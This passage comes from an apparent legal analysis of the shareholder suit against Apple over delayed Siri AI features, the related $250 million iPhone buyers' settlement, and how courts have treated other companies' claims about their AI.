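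Most of Apple's recovery came too late to affect the damages calculation. The price first closed above its class-period high on 20 October 2025, at $262.24, according to Stock Analysis' *Apple Inc. (AAPL)*. It stood at $344.17 on 5 November 2026, according to YCharts' *Apple, Inc. (AAPL)*. Apple is therefore right to call the falls temporary, but the limit on damages doesn't take into account prices after the 90th day. An investor who kept the shares and now has a large profit could still recover damages, on the reasoning that someone who had bought at a price not inflated by the alleged deception would have made the same later gains.

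Apple may also argue that the recovery in its share price shows that investors never considered the disclosures important. The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Metzler Investment v. Corinthian Colleges* (2008), where the share price recovered from a 10% fall within three trading days. But Apple's shares did not return to their 7 March 2025 close of $239.07 until September, and by then investors had half a year of other news to consider.

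## How related and similar cases have ended

Apple agreed to settle the iPhone buyers' suit, *Landsheft v. Apple*, for $250 million while its motion to dismiss was still pending. Judge Wise has not ruled in either that case or the shareholder case on whether Apple deceived anyone about Siri.

### The iPhone buyers' suit

Peter Landsheft sued on 19 March 2025, 12 days after Apple announced the delay, and seven similar suits later joined his. Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes the combined complaint of July 2025, which had 69 named plaintiffs and 54 claims. The buyers alleged that Apple had advertised Siri features that did not yet exist, and that without the advertising they would have paid less for their iPhones or not bought them.

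The buyers sued under California's consumer and warranty statutes and the consumer protection laws of 37 other states. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) also lists claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract, breach of warranty and unjust enrichment. The buyers revised their complaint on 1 May 2026 to fit the settlement. Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) still predicted that the features would not exist "for two or more years, if ever", but Apple released them four and a half months later.

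Apple moved to dismiss on 25 September 2025. Its lawyers, quoted by MacRumors, said the buyers were complaining about "the timing of release of two features" when Apple had already delivered nearly two dozen. The buyers had also received better cameras, chips and displays. Apple argued that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time, that the plaintiffs had not shown they relied on any particular statement, and that a delay did not breach a warranty.

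The "only two features" defense is a weak answer to the false advertising claim, since delivering Genmoji does not make an advertisement for Siri true. It is more useful for disputing how much each buyer lost. In the shareholder case, it could also help Apple on scienter, because a company that delivered most of its AI features roughly on schedule had some reason to expect to deliver the rest.

Apple filed its last brief on the motion on 3 December 2025. Five days later, at the end of a second full day of mediation, the two sides reached an agreement in principle.

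### Why the buyers did not need to prove intent

Consumer law mainly protects people from misleading advertisements, regardless of the advertiser's state of mind. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law depends mainly on whether an advertisement is likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. The state's False Advertising Law covers statements that a company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were misleading. Breach of contract or warranty usually depends on whether the company supplied what it promised. Some other states' laws are stricter, but of the buyers' main claims, only common-law fraud required proof of a state of mind close to scienter.

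If Apple's executives sincerely believed in June 2024 that engineers would finish the new Siri within a year, that belief would defeat a Section 10(b) claim based on the schedule. It would not necessarily defeat a consumer's claim that the iPhone 16 advertisements gave a false impression of what the phone could do.

The buyers also had access to evidence that the shareholders lack. The PSLRA's pause on discovery does not apply to consumer suits, so Apple began handing over documents in December 2025, while its motion to dismiss was still undecided. Apple eventually produced 14,471 documents and answered written questions about the development and timing of the Siri features. The buyers' lawyers also interviewed an Apple employee.

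According to the settlement agreement, this discovery confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing" of the Apple Intelligence features in dispute. Apple might cite the word "existence" to support Federighi's account of a working prototype. But the two sides negotiated the wording, and it does not indicate when the features existed or how well they worked. The buyers' lawyers may know those details, but the National Pension Service cannot ask Apple for the same records until its own case reaches discovery.

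### What the buyers will receive

The buyers measured their loss as a "price premium", the extra people paid because of the Siri advertising. Their survey expert, Steven Gaskin, used conjoint analysis, which infers how much respondents value each feature from their repeated choices between products with different features and prices. Gaskin compared an iPhone with "Basic Siri" to one with "AI Enhanced Siri" and estimated a premium of 5.5%.

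That was $61.06 per phone at an average price of about $1,110. The total for roughly 37 million phones was $2.26 billion, about nine times what Apple agreed to pay.

The estimate assumed that buyers never received the features. Apple replied that a delay justified smaller damages than a complete failure to deliver, and that any damages would disappear once the software arrived. It relied on *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013), in which a judge refused to certify a class after a software update had given customers what they paid for. Loeb & Loeb point out that no court ruled on Apple's argument because the case settled. The argument would be little use against the shareholders, because an investor who bought at an inflated price and sold at a loss in March 2025 did not get the money back when Apple released Siri AI in 2026.

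Each buyer is due to receive $25 per phone, but the amount can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on the number of claims. If the lawyers receive the full $70 million in fees they said they might request, and other costs match their estimates, about $174 million will remain for buyers:

| Phones claimed | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95, the maximum |
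| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7.0 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37.1 million | 100% | $4.69 |

In November 2026, the buyers' lawyers said claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). Payments would be that high only if people filed claims for fewer than about 8% of the phones. In three of the four settlements the lawyers had offered for comparison, fewer than 4% of class members filed claims, and a similar rate here would bring the payment to the maximum. The deadline for claims is 21 December 2026.

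Judge Wise gave the buyers' settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, the same day she paused the shareholder case. She first scheduled the final hearing for September 2027 but later moved it to 24 February 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026). Buyers will receive nothing unless she grants final approval.

The judge has already rejected one objection to the iPhone buyers' settlement. Pomerantz, the firm that filed Tucker's shareholder suit, also represented five of the buyers. It argued that the settlement did not account for large differences in the value of buyers' claims and that she should consider dividing the class. She replied that the underlying value of the Siri features was the same on every eligible phone.

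### Why the settlement leaves the shareholder case open

Some news reports described the buyers' suit incorrectly. Claims Journal's *Apple Settles Lawsuit Over Late Siri AI Features For $250 Million* (2026) called it "a shareholder lawsuit" and said the plaintiffs claimed harm to shareholders. A nearly identical article, The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), correctly called it a consumer class action. The Next Web noted the confusion and pointed out that Apple still faced legal exposure over Siri after the settlement.

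The agreement requires buyers to give up claims about their phones but expressly excludes the National Pension Service's case, which it refers to by its older name, Coral Springs. Someone who bought both an iPhone 16 and Apple shares in September 2024 could therefore take the phone payment and remain in the proposed shareholder class.

The agreement also excludes *In re Apple Inc. AI Derivative Litigation*, another case before Judge Wise. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually accusing its directors or officers of harming it, and any damages normally go to the company.

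Apple denied wrongdoing when it settled. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) makes no finding on the merits and bars using the settlement as evidence of liability in other cases, so Kessler Topaz cannot present the $250 million as an admission. The payment would be weak evidence of fraud anyway, because Apple faced claims that did not require proof of intent, and damages were estimated at more than $2 billion.

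### Apple's earlier shareholder case

The closest precedent for the shareholder suit is *In re Apple Inc. Securities Litigation*, in which investors sued Apple, Cook and Maestri over falling demand for iPhones. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the motion to dismiss on 2 June 2020.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2020) summarizes investors' allegations about statements made over almost a year and a half. The investors alleged that Apple had slowed older iPhones with a software update, pushing customers to upgrade early, and had concealed declining sales in China. Apple argued that the complaint was confusingly organized, that none of the statements was false or otherwise actionable, and that the evidence of scienter was too weak. It also disputed loss causation for some statements.

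The judge dismissed most of the claims but let the investors sue over remarks Cook made on an analyst call on 1 November 2018. Cook had said that some emerging markets were under pressure, but added, "I would not put China in that category". Within days, according to the complaint, Apple told its largest manufacturers to curb production. On 2 January 2019, it cut its quarterly sales forecast by up to $9 billion, partly because of US-China trade tensions. Its shares fell 10% the next day, erasing $74 billion of market value.

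The claim survived because so little time passed between Cook's words and Apple's actions. Carrier Management quotes the judge as writing that, without a natural disaster or similar event, it was "simply implausible" that Cook did not know demand was falling. She also thought Apple's decision to stop reporting iPhone unit sales suggested that it expected them to decline.

The closest parallel in the Siri case to Cook's remark about China is his January 2025 promise that the new Siri would arrive within months, but the evidence about it is weaker. The China remark described current business conditions, while the Siri promise was a forecast and may fall within the safe harbor. Apple allegedly cut production within days of the China remark, but it announced the Siri delay 36 days after the promise. A chief executive is also more likely to know about a major production cut than about the results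 of software tests. If the National Pension Service could show that Apple had decided by late January to delay Siri, the two situations would look much more alike.

Other parts of the 2020 order may also help Apple. The judge noted that the investors' confidential witnesses gave conflicting dates for when iPhone sales in China began to fall. Kessler Topaz's varying descriptions of the Siri prototype could be criticized in the same way. The judge also accepted news articles as evidence of what the market knew, though not as proof that their contents were true. Apple could ask Judge Wise to treat press coverage of the Siri schedule the same way, to show that investors knew the features would come later.

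The earlier complaint contained more detail about the executives' share sales than the present one. It alleged that Maestri's proceeds were 130% higher than in the preceding period of equal length, and Cook's 24% higher. The judge still dismissed most of the claims, so the less detailed allegations here are unlikely to make up for weak evidence elsewhere.

The investors eventually recovered $490 million. According to Robbins Geller's *Apple Inc. Class Action Lawsuit* (2025), a page from the firm that represented them, this was the third-largest securities class action recovery in the district's history. A company can therefore get most of a complaint dismissed and still face a very expensive case. But the recovery was less than 1% of the market value Apple lost in one day.

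### Rulings on other companies' AI claims

Judges have applied the ordinary rules of securities fraud to companies accused of exaggerating their AI. The results have depended largely on how specific the companies' statements were and whether investors sued under a law that required proof of intent.

In *Dolly v. GitLab* (2025), a judge in the same federal district as Judge Wise dismissed an investor suit over GitLab's AI features for software developers, mainly because most of the statements the investors challenged were either too vague to sue over or not shown to be false. Apple can make the same argument about "a big leap forward for Siri", but less easily about a film in which Siri answers a particular question.

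The automation software company UiPath won dismissal, on scienter, of a suit accusing it of falsely promoting the success of a new development strategy. According to Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good*, a New York judge found that the investors' latest complaint had not fixed earlier faults and did not show that the defendants had intentionally inflated the share price. The case is only a partial parallel, because the reported dispute concerned a business strategy and not whether a product worked. Still, a second complaint may fail for the same reasons as the first, and this matters if amending the complaint may be a plaintiff's best hope of improving its evidence.

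Investors did better in *In re GigaCloud Technology Securities Litigation* (2025), also in New York. They alleged that GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, had overstated its use of AI in logistics when it first sold shares to the public. The judge let them proceed under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in the documents for a share offering and does not require plaintiffs to prove scienter. The National Pension Service cannot sue Apple under Section 11, because its claims concern trading in existing shares.

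A Section 10(b) claim can also survive when a company makes specific statements about what its AI does. In *In re Upstart Holdings Securities Litigation* (2023), a federal judge in Ohio let part of a suit proceed against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. Investors alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its model performed and could adapt to changes in the economy. Those statements can be checked against loan results. The statement that Siri could find a flight in a user's email can also be checked, but only against what the software could do in June 2024, and there is no public record of that.

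Regulators have found it easier to act when a company published a specific performance figure. The Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising software that could identify AI-written text with more than 98% accuracy, when it was 53% accurate in testing. Apple never gave the public a success rate for the new Siri, so the internal figure of two-thirds to 80% does not directly contradict any of its statements. It may show, however, that the demonstration made Siri look more reliable than it was.

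### The Visa ruling and the App Store claim

A suit against Visa is closer to the App Store claim than any of the AI cases are. Investors accused Visa of concealing anticompetitive practices in its debit card business, over which the US Department of Justice also sued. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed the investors' suit for a second time. According to Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good*, the investors still had not shown that the alleged omissions caused their losses.

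The National Pension Service also alleges that Apple hid its reasons for restricting competition. Even if Judge Wise accepts that allegation, she could dismiss the App Store claim, as the judge did in the Visa case, if the complaint does not connect the hidden reasons to a fall in Apple's share price.

Apple's investors have better evidence than Visa's did of how the alleged secret came out. A company can dispute the accusations in a government complaint. In *Loos v. Immersion* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that the announcement of an investigation does not by itself establish loss causation, because investors can only speculate about whether it will uncover fraud. But in the Epic Games case, Apple's own managers testified about the revenue at stake. The National Pension Service can plausibly answer the objection that defeated Visa's investors by pointing to the fall in Apple's share price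 on 26 February 2025, after that testimony.

### What the numbers say about one case

Stanford Law School's Securities Class Action Clearinghouse and the consulting firm Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related shareholder class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These counts are not limited to suits like the one against Apple, which accuse a company of exaggerating what its own products can do.

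Over the longer term, roughly half of all federal shareholder class actions that have ended were dismissed. Nearly all the others settled, and very few reached a verdict. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a case, but it helps little in predicting how Judge Wise will rule.

The statistics record one outcome per case, even when the court treats the claims in it differently. Apple's earlier case counts as a settlement, although the judge first dismissed most of the claims. A similar ruling here could dismiss the Siri claim and keep the App Store claim. The case would still count as surviving the motion to dismiss, so the statistics would not show that the Siri claim had failed.

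A dismissal rate for AI cases alone would be even less reliable because so few have ended. If judges had dismissed six of the first ten, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 26% to 88%. Early results in a new category also tend to overstate the share of dismissals, because a judge can dismiss a weak case within a year or two, while a stronger one may take several more years to settle.

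The cases also differ in ways that matter more than their shared subject. Unlike most plaintiffs in AI-related suits, the National Pension Service has sworn testimony and a contempt ruling to support half of its complaint, but it has to wait for the Supreme Court to decide whether that ruling was correct.
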